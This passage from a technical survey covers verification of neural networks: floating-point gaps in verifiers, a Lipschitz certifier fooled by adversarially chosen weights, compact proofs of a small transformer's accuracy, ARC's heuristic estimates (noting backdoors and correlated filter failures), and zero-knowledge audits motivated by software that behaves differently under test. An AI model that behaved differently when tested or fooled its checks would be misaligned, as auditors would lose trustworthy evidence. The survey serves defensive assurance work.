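| α-CROWN | external program, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
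| α-CROWN | external program, graphics processor | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

Importing optimised slopes saved time but proved nothing new. George and colleagues infer that further progress needs tighter bounds on the middle layers, or splitting. The external program proved 13 problems safe, but its answers count as checked only when Lean replays the bounds behind them. At least seven of the 13 therefore still depended on trusting that program.

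The library also covers networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, and controllers, for which it bounds a quantity that must decrease for the controlled system to be stable. Simulating 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit inside Lean is slow. In one controller experiment, a search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

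### What a Lean check leaves to trust

Lean's kernel checks theorems, such as the one about intervals, but checking a particular network often means only running a program written in Lean. The MNIST_FC runs used the processor's ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, and the kernel cannot check calculations with those. A reader who accepts the six results is therefore also trusting Lean's compiler and the processor, and assuming that rounding did not make the computed bounds invalid.

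George and colleagues list openly which parts have proofs and which do not:

| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Interval rules for the supported operations | theorem in Lean |
| CROWN rules | theorems for some operations only |
| Conversion of a TorchLean program into a graph | theorem for a restricted class of programs |
| Bounds from an external solver | replay by a Lean program, or trust in the solver if nobody replays them |
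| Code for graphics processors | assumption, supported by tests |
| Match between real hardware and Lean's model of 32-bit arithmetic | assumption |

Attention is the central operation in language models, and fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute it in blocks to reduce memory traffic. TorchLean contains a theorem that its formal version of FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. The theorem is about two mathematical definitions, so it would remain true even if the code on the graphics processor contained a bug.

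### When the proof concerns a different copy

A developer typically trains a network in PyTorch and exports it to ONNX, the exchange format that most verifiers read. Some exporters record only the operations from one sample run, so they can miss branches that the network would take on other inputs. Conversion can also change a convention without raising an error.

Padding, the rule for handling missing neighbours at the edge of an image, is a simple example. Image networks often combine each pixel with its neighbours. Suppose a single row of pixels has values between 0 and 1, and each unit adds up a pixel and its neighbours on either side. If the software treats missing neighbours as 0, the sum at the end of the row is at most 2. If it repeats the edge pixel, the sum can reach 3. A certificate for the limit of 2 is therefore correct for an exported copy that fills in zeros but false for a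 deployed network that repeats the edge pixel, even though the two networks might give the same answer on most images.

Language models have a similar convention, the causal mask, which stops each position in the text from using information from later positions. A wrong mask lets later positions affect earlier ones, but the model still runs and produces plausible output. George and colleagues warn that such errors are especially dangerous for verification, because everything appears consistent even though the property being tested has changed.

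TorchLean makes padding, masks and array dimensions part of each operation's definition, and uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it. This prevents a mismatch between the network that runs and the one in the proofs, but only for networks that people write and run in TorchLean. For networks from elsewhere, such as those in MNIST_FC, a Python script translates the ONNX file and the property for Lean. If the script mistranslates the padding rule, the Lean check will still succeed. A sceptic can run the original and translated networks on the same inputs and compare the outputs, but that tests only the inputs tried.

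### Why exact-number proofs can fail on hardware

Even a perfect copy of the network computes with rounded numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. This makes (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equal 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, though both are 1 in exact arithmetic.

A layer of a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. This variation in order is one reason a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

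Rounding can also break a property that the mathematical function has. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, it always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003, so a proof that the exact function never decreases does not carry over to the program.

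In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that robustness verifiers had certified as safe but that the deployed network misclassified.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, despite rounding in the verifier's own calculations. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given the precision, rounding and order of operations used when it runs. They found that every verifier they tested could be made to give wrong results about a deployed network's behaviour.

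More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because a verifier that computes with exact fractions perfectly describes a network that uses exact numbers, and the deployed network does not use them.

Interval arithmetic guards against rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but the interval can still miss the deployed machine's result if the machine adds in a different order from the verifier. For the sum of 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, a verifier that adds 10⁸ and 1 first gets the interval from 10⁸ to 10⁸ + 8. Subtracting 10⁸ leaves the interval from 0 to 8, which contains both possible results, 0 and 1. If the verifier cancels 10⁸ and −10⁸ first, every step is exact and the interval contains only 1, so it misses the 0 that a machine can get by adding 10⁸ and 1 first.

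Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed network always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies, a verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect this is NP-hard, and they show that natural shortcuts, such as adding the largest numbers first, can miss that order.

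### Certifiers with machine-checked proofs

Rounding can cause problems in both the certifier's computation and the network's. Researchers have largely solved the problem for the certifier's computation, at least for small networks.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. The predicted class stays ahead for every input within distance ε if its lead over each other class is greater than L × ε. For example, if the lead is 5 and L is 10, moving the input by 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 3, so the prediction is robust at that distance.

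To compute L, the certifier finds an upper limit on how much each layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiplies these limits together. A ReLU never increases a distance, so it needs no extra factor. The certifier computes L once per network, and each later check takes only a few subtractions and comparisons.

Tobler and colleagues also showed why pen-and-paper proofs are not enough. In an earlier certifier with no machine-checked proof, they found two programming errors and a rounding fault, each of which could produce false certificates. On a network chosen to expose one of the errors, that certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. They found violations for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

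The verified certifier gives bounds almost as tight as the unverified program's. On a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units, it certified 95.74% of test images, 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified program. It is slower because it computes with exact fractions. Finding the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one with 1,536 hidden units that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The certifier also accepts only networks without biases, the constants that most networks add in each layer.

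*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for another kind of certificate, Farkas vectors, so the checker never rounds. It also includes a proof that if a system of linear constraints in d variables has no solution, some Farkas vector with at most d + 1 nonzero weights shows this, which limits how long the certificate has to be.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that tries to prove automatically that the mathematical rules of a bound-propagation method are sound for networks of any architecture. A successful proof rules out mistakes in the rules, but not in the software that implements them. That software usually rounds its calculations, and LeCates and Wu write that their own program, like the leading verifiers, gives guarantees only up to floating-point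 rounding.

### Allowing for the network's own rounding

All of these methods assume that the network computes exactly. Lipschitz certifiers overestimate how fast the scores can change, and it was reasonable to hope that this margin for error would keep them safe anyway. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the verified certifier he had helped to write.

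For normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for the digit classifier, his search through ordinary images found none. But when an adversary could choose the weights, the verified certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images for a digit classifier with normal accuracy, and 24 of those certificates were false. For two other networks, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates. These counts are minimums, since the search could miss some.

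Rounding may therefore be a minor problem for an honest developer with an ordinary 32-bit network. But a certificate is meant to be reliable without the reader assuming the developer is honest, and the certifier could not distinguish the two kinds of network.

No larger Lipschitz constant would fix this. Rounding can move an output by a fixed step however close two inputs are, so the change per unit of distance has no limit. Murray instead adds a separate allowance D for rounding. The new test requires

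lead > L × ε + D,

where D covers rounding at the tested input and at every other input within distance ε. With a lead of 5 and L × ε equal to 3, the input passes if D is below 2. The certifier also confirms that no number in the computation can grow too large for the format.

The allowance makes some robust inputs fail. Murray measured the share of test inputs certified for six networks running in 32-bit arithmetic:

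| Task | Ignoring the network's rounding | With the allowance | With a measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

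The last column is for a developer who can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic before release and measure how far the 32-bit results deviate.

The photograph network lost 27 percentage points, while the 62-class character network, which has the same hidden layers, lost about one. The photograph network's inputs are much larger relative to the distance ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. On average, its allowance for rounding was slightly larger than its allowance for changes to the input.

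Murray made the method fast enough to be practical by replacing most of the slow exact arithmetic with 64-bit arithmetic whose rounding errors the program tracks. This cut the preparation time for the photograph network from 19 hours to about 20 seconds. Each check then took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

He also compared his certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knows of that allows for the network's rounding and handles networks of this size. ERAN uses bound propagation and adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication, and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray adjusted ERAN to undercount the rounding, which favoured ERAN in the comparison. On the digit classifier, ERAN kept 99.6% of the verified accuracy it reached without rounding, but on the other four networks it kept between 1.3% and 70%. Murray's certifier kept at least 98.3% on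 four of the five networks and 76.6% on the photographs.

In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified anything. This is a serious limit for large AI systems, because modern accelerators favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats. Lipschitz certification has scaled to networks with billions of parameters, but only by assuming exact arithmetic.

Murray checked his theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrices, but his certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. A user can therefore choose the Dafny certifier, which is verified but ignores the network's rounding, or Murray's newer one, which accounts for the rounding but requires trust in its code.

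### Checking the program or changing its arithmetic

Another approach is to verify the deployed program directly. General-purpose verifiers for C code model floating-point numbers bit by bit, so in principle they could prove properties of a network as implemented. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

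The difficulty is partly that C does not fix the exact values of functions such as the exponential, and these values differ between software libraries. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the results.

A developer can instead choose arithmetic that is easier to reason about. Quantised networks store their weights as small integers, and some run entirely on integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the totals fit the format, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. In 32-bit integer arithmetic, 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ add up to 1 in any order. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers and has a known limit on its rounding error, as a route to practical soundness. Quantising changes the network, however, so a certificate for the original no longer applies. The developer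 has to measure the quantised version's accuracy and prove the property for it.

The remaining option is to keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of operations. Interval bounds that follow the same order then cover the deployed network's output. But the developer must know that order in full and preserve it through every change of processor, library or batch size. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking other people's neural-network computations, avoids exact reproducibility because it slows computation and takes engineering effort. It accepts a result if each operation's output lies within a tolerance for rounding, so the network can keep using its normal, fast code.

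## Short proofs about a small transformer's accuracy

Bound propagation uses a network's weights and architecture but no explanation of what the network has learned. Such an explanation could make a proof much shorter. For example, if a network picks the largest of several numbers by ranking them, a proof may be able to treat thousands of inputs as one case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to use such an explanation to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The explanation came from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's weights carry out its task.

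### The verifier and its two extremes

The proof relies on a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a number. The verifier is sound if this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, even when the explanation is wrong. A single theorem proves the verifier sound for all networks with the same architecture, and running the verifier on a particular network completes the proof. To check the result, a sceptic has to check the theorem and repeat the run.

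Two simple verifiers need no explanation of how the model works. One always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy, which is sound but useless. The other, brute force, tries every input and returns the exact accuracy. Useful verifiers fall between these extremes, and researchers judge them by how close their bounds come to the true accuracy and how much computation they take.

Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers with a single attention layer, followed only by the step that scores the possible answers. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of these inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic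 operations per network, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

Gross and colleagues proved their theorems on paper, some only in outline. The theorems are also about exact numbers, but the verifiers and networks use floating-point arithmetic. The researchers left closing that gap to future work.

### How the networks find the largest number

An attention layer scores each number in the input, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the numbers' contributions to the answer. One part of the model's parameters, the attention circuit, sets the scores. Another part, the output circuit, determines how much each number contributes to each of the 64 possible answers.

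In the trained networks, the attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number rises by 1. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is 1 smaller. If an input contains 50 and 53, the 53 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 50. The output circuit then mostly copies, meaning each number adds more to its own answer than to any other. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about one input in 7,000.

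Two other parts of the network mattered little. One makes the result depend on the order of the numbers, and the other lets the last number influence the answer without passing through the attention layer.

### Treating many inputs as one case

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input (20, 7, 53, 31), the correct answer is 53, the largest number, and the network reads its answer from the last position, which holds 31. If order has no effect, any wrong answer's lead over 53 on this input lies between its leads on (20, 20, 53, 31) and (7, 7, 53, 31). So a wrong answer that trails 53 on both of those inputs also trails it on the original.

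The verifier therefore needs to test only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Order has a small effect, so the verifier assumes the most harmful order. The number of combinations scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the verifier saves more work by computing each number's effects once and reusing them. This "cubic" verifier proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force.

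The cubic verifier's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer inputs, some with numbers up to 127. For numbers up to 63, the cubic verifier proved average accuracies of 94.1% for the largest of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force for twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

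### Cheaper proofs with weaker bounds

To reduce the computation further, a verifier has to avoid looking at three numbers at a time. Numbers well below the largest get so little weight that it hardly matters which ones they are. The verifier can therefore choose a gap, say 3, and assume that every number at least 3 below the largest does as much harm as the worst of them. If an input contains another number within the gap, the verifier counts the network's answer as wrong. For one network, this meant counting 6.9% of inputs as wrong.

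Finding good gaps naively can take longer than brute force. But the prover can find them in advance and supply a list, which works as a certificate because the verifier only has to test the gaps.

Looking at fewer numbers at once means bounding parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another −10y, each with an error of at most 0.1, and y is either 0 or 1. The total is never below −0.2. A verifier that minimises the parts separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 1 in the second, and gets −10.2. If it first moves the average effect of y from one part to the other, the large terms cancel, and the bound is no worse than −0.4. This rearrangement raised the average accuracy that the basic lower-compute verifier could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%.

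The verifier can also save computation on the networks' attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number being scored. The rows are nearly the same, so one rising list of 64 scores describes most of the table. When Gross and colleagues split the table into simple patterns, the strongest was about 620 times as large as the next. The verifier can use the strongest pattern and put a limit on the rest.

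The researchers built 102 verifiers: brute force, the cubic one and 100 cheaper variants. The table gives averages for some of them over the 151 networks:

| Verifier | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Cheaper, with gaps and rearrangement | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Same, with attention scores simplified | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Same, with the cheapest limit on the remaining scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

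Simplifying the attention scores did not reduce the count for networks this small, but it makes the work of handling the scores grow more slowly as networks get larger.

### What the bounds say about the explanation

Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They used verifiers that replace a network's attention table with its strongest pattern, and compared the results across networks. The closer a network's table was to that pattern, the higher the proved accuracy tended to be. For one group of verifiers, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

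The relation reverses across different kinds of verifier, and those that use more of the explanation tend to prove weaker bounds. Each simplification discards some detail of the real network, and the bound must hold even if the missing detail lowers accuracy as much as possible. A weak bound is therefore evidence of a poor explanation only when other proofs that use similar compute give stronger ones.

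The bounds are less impressive as evidence of accuracy. If one of these networks made 8 mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, the Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound of 99.8% on its accuracy, with 95% confidence. The cubic proof avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, but its 95.3% bound allows the network to fail on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues present their proofs mainly as a way to measure how well researchers understand a network.

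### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of a network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and independent, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about ±0.1. Unless a proof shows that the errors cancel, its bound has to allow for a sum of ±1.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several stages. The attention table is the product of four matrices (tables of numbers). After removing the main patterns from each matrix, Gross and colleagues asked how much the remaining error could change the difference between two scores in the same row. For one network, multiplying out the matrices gave the true answer, 1.85. The table compares this with limits from other methods. The last column divides each figure by 7, roughly the amount by which these scores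 rise when a number rises by 1 (before the network scales them down to the 1.24 given earlier):

| Method | Largest difference | In steps of one number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound each matrix by how far it can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
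| Bound each matrix by the overall size of its entries | 2,732 | 390 |

An error of 0.3 steps rarely changes which number gets the most weight. With an error of 14 steps, the verifier can't rule out that the network gives more weight to 40 than to 53. The methods that avoid multiplying the matrices need less computation for large networks, but their limits are so loose that they prove a much lower accuracy. The limit of 97 is about 52 times the true value, as it would be if each of the four matrices loosened the limit by a factor of 2.7.

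A deep network has many more stages at which slack can multiply. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when errors don't build up across layers, there is often no short explanation of why. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem, and list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments or sampling as possible ways to handle compounding errors.

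### Follow-up work on other small networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the same approach to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier research groups had given different explanations of how networks trained on this kind of task work.

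The verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it then calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of every other answer's in that network, and the most this lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 10 and could shrink by at most 6, the real network must also be correct on that input. If the lead could shrink by 12, the verifier counts the real network as wrong on that input.

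In the new explanation from Wu and colleagues, an answer's score depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. This makes all 14,400 inputs equivalent, so one run of the idealised network covers them. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks but gave a bound of zero for about half. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as a network lacking part of the structure that the explanation requires. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks without these known defects.

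One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues warn against treating this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and their choices may have been too pessimistic. A bound of zero is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound would be strong evidence for it.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier researchers had explained much of how these networks work but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box or listed its output for every input. The paper explains that the layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one strip of the area under a curve. According to Wu and colleagues, this explanation makes it possible to bound the network's error in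 linear time.

Another option is to change the network to fit the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, which aims to scale up compact proofs. Fine-tuning could shrink the unexplained errors before the verifier has to bound them. The proof would apply only to the altered network, so the developer would have to deploy that version.

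Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, though Jaburi helped develop the method. They add that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

### Typical-case estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the largest-of-K work, expects proofs to remain unworkable for large networks. ARC explains in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC proposes instead to assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and to make a best guess on that basis. For example, anyone who treats the decimal digits of π as random will estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic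 explanation, and the conclusion of such an explanation can change when someone finds more structure.

ARC applied this approach to the largest-of-K network. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of using worst-case bounds as the proof does. It is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by how much surprise it leaves, counted in bits. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Treating each output as a coin toss gives 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits, including one bit for the observation itself. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the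 other, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Before anyone finds that pattern, the best guess is that the circuit outputs TRUE about 75% of the time, rather than 100%.

The circuit's estimate was too low, but an estimate of safety can also be too high. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and nobody has pointed out a connection between them. Multiplying the two rates gives the default guess that both filters miss 0.01% of harmful requests. Like the agents that ran the same model, filters with a shared weakness would fail together far more often than that.

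A sceptic who accepts the guess gives up soundness. A developer who knows about the filters' shared weakness could leave it out, and every step of the published calculation would still be correct. A critic who finds the weakness can use it to correct the estimate, but the critic then has to search for it. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusions robust. It also suggests developing the explanation alongside the network during training, partly to account for any backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A sceptic would still need a reason to believe that the search was thorough.

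Random sampling is a harder baseline to beat than proof because it takes little compute and comes with a stated probability of error. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reoriented its research in 2025 around outperforming sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on predicting rare outputs, presents the underlying conjecture that a method using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Rare failures are a good target for such methods because a random sample may contain none of them.

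The first clear success came in May 2026, when *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gave a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a plain layered network without attention, on random inputs. The method never runs the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. But these networks are untrained and have random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with the extension to trained networks not yet done. ARC has also published *AlgZoo*, a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each that researchers have yet to explain.

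## Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden model passed a test

To check a proof tree or a compact proof, a sceptic needs the network's weights. Many developers keep these secret because they were expensive to train and a competitor who obtained them could run the same model. An auditor who can't see the weights usually has to take the developer's word for how the model did on a test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between laws that require evidence, such as the EU's AI Act, and companies' need to protect the models and data under audit. It cites the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, which showed that engineers can program software to behave differently under test than in normal use.

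A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model reaches a given score on a given test without revealing the model's weights. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985, and researchers now apply them to language models with billions of parameters. The proof covers only the test cases used, so its usefulness depends as much on how the auditor chooses them as on the cryptography.

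### Committing to a model and proving its score

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. Suppose an auditor wants evidence that the model is at least 95% accurate. The audit and its follow-up have four steps:

1. The company commits to its model. It joins the weights to a long random string, computes a short fingerprint of the result and gives the fingerprint to the auditor.
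2. The auditor fixes the test, which is a set of claims with their correct decisions.
3. The company proves that it holds weights and a random string that match the fingerprint, and that a model with these weights decides at least 95% of the test claims correctly.
4. Once the model is in use, the company sends each customer a proof with the decision. The customer can check that the model behind the same fingerprint reached that decision from the customer's own data.

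The fingerprint is the commitment. It must be binding, meaning nobody can feasibly find two sets of weights that match it, so the company can't swap the model after the audit. It must also be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights. Hiding requires the random string, because without it, someone who suspected that the company was using a particular public model could compute that model's fingerprint and compare the two.

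The proof in step 3 needs three properties. The first, completeness, means that the auditor accepts if the model passes the test and both sides follow the protocol.

Knowledge soundness means that if the auditor accepts, the company has weights that match the commitment and pass the test. Proving only that such weights exist would not be enough. The commitment is a fingerprint far shorter than the weights, so a vast number of possible weight files share it, and some of them may well pass even though nobody can find them. Cryptographers therefore require an extractor, a procedure that could recover passing weights from any program able to convince the auditor. The extractor may restart the program and run it again with different challenges. A real auditor can't control the company's software this way, so it can't use the extractor to steal the weights.

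Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true. Formally, a proof has this property if someone without the weights could simulate the company's messages so well that no feasible computation could tell them from the real ones. The messages then can't contain useful information about the weights. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, people in the cryptocurrency business often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is merely short. If the weights are public, the developer doesn't need zero knowledge and can use a proof that takes less computation.

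### How the auditor avoids repeating the computation

The prover first rewrites the model's run as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of these operations come from multiplying matrices, where each entry of the product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets an auditor check a long sum without adding it up.

Suppose the company has committed to the four numbers 2, 5, 3 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula

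f(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y + xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The company sends the auditor the line 7 + 3x, which it gets by adding f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). The auditor checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 7 and 10, add up to 17. The auditor then picks a random number for x, say 4, where the line's value is 19. The company now sends f(4, y), which is 6 + 7y, and the auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, 6 and 13, add up to 19. The auditor picks a random y, say 5, where the value is 41. Finally, the company uses its commitment to prove that f(4, 5) is indeed 41.

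If the company claims a total of 18, it has to send a false line, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, here x = 1, so unless the auditor happens to pick 1, the company carries a false claim into the next round. At the end, the false claim conflicts with the committed numbers. The systems described here typically use primes of about 256 bits, so it is practically impossible for the auditor to pick a value that lets the company escape.

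The procedure takes two rounds for four numbers and only 30 for a billion. For a matrix product, the company sends quadratic formulas instead of lines, but the procedure is otherwise the same. The company can also replace each of the auditor's random picks with a hash of the messages so far, which produces a single file that anyone can check later.

Non-linear functions such as ReLU need a different method because they are not short combinations of additions and multiplications. The prover and the auditor agree on a table of inputs and outputs. For ReLU on whole numbers from −128 to 127, the table has 256 rows, including (−3, 0) and (3, 3). The prover then shows that each input-output pair it used is a row in the table. The work required grows with the size of the table and the number of lookups.

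### Why proving costs far more than running the model

The November 2026 survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs are slow and measures six provers. AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, which take several machine operations to multiply. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the run. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, these values and the related data take up about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The prover can run on an 80-gigabyte processor only because it handles one layer at a time. It must also commit to much of this data and later prove individual values from it.

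For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues found that proving took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer.

Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time when a model runs normally, but it may not when someone proves the run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports timings of the main proving operations for four language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Multiplications by the models' weights took only 4 to 6 seconds of a total of 41 to 59. Between 56% and 64% of the time went to softmax, the non-linear function that turns attention scores into attention weights. One of the models has 32 attention heads in each layer, and each head scores every pair of positions in the text. With 512 positions, softmax must process 8.4 million scores per layer.

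Other proof systems divide proving time differently among operations. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), one matrix multiplication took about five times as long to prove as a softmax, even after Wang reduced the work by checking the whole product through one random combination of its entries, much as Freivalds's test does. For a 24 × 7,168 matrix times a 7,168 × 512 matrix, this check cuts the number of constraints from about 88 million to about 3.8 million. Xia and colleagues likewise found that which operation takes the most work to prove depends on the proof system and the length of the input.

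### Current proving times and proof sizes

The table gives figures for language models, whose input length is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Xia and colleagues measured the DeepProve figures themselves and took the zkLLM figures from that system's developers. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Parameters | System | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
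| 0.27 billion | DeepProve | one run on 64 tokens | 270 s | 2.8 s | 12.7 MB |
| 0.27 billion | DeepProve | one run on 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | 5.1 s | 18.1 MB |
| 1.1–1.5 billion | zkLLMPoT | test score on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 0.4 s | 17–20 MB |
| 13 billion | zkLLMPoT | test score on 512 tokens | 131 s | under 0.5 s | – |
| 13 billion | zkLLM | one run on 2,048 tokens | 803 s | – | under 0.2 MB |
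| 671 billion | ZK-DeepSeek | one matrix multiplication, 24 tokens | 204,138 s | 0.3 s | 32–36 KB |

Checking takes seconds at most, even for the largest models. Proving times are hard to compare because the hardware, the proof systems and the claims all differ.

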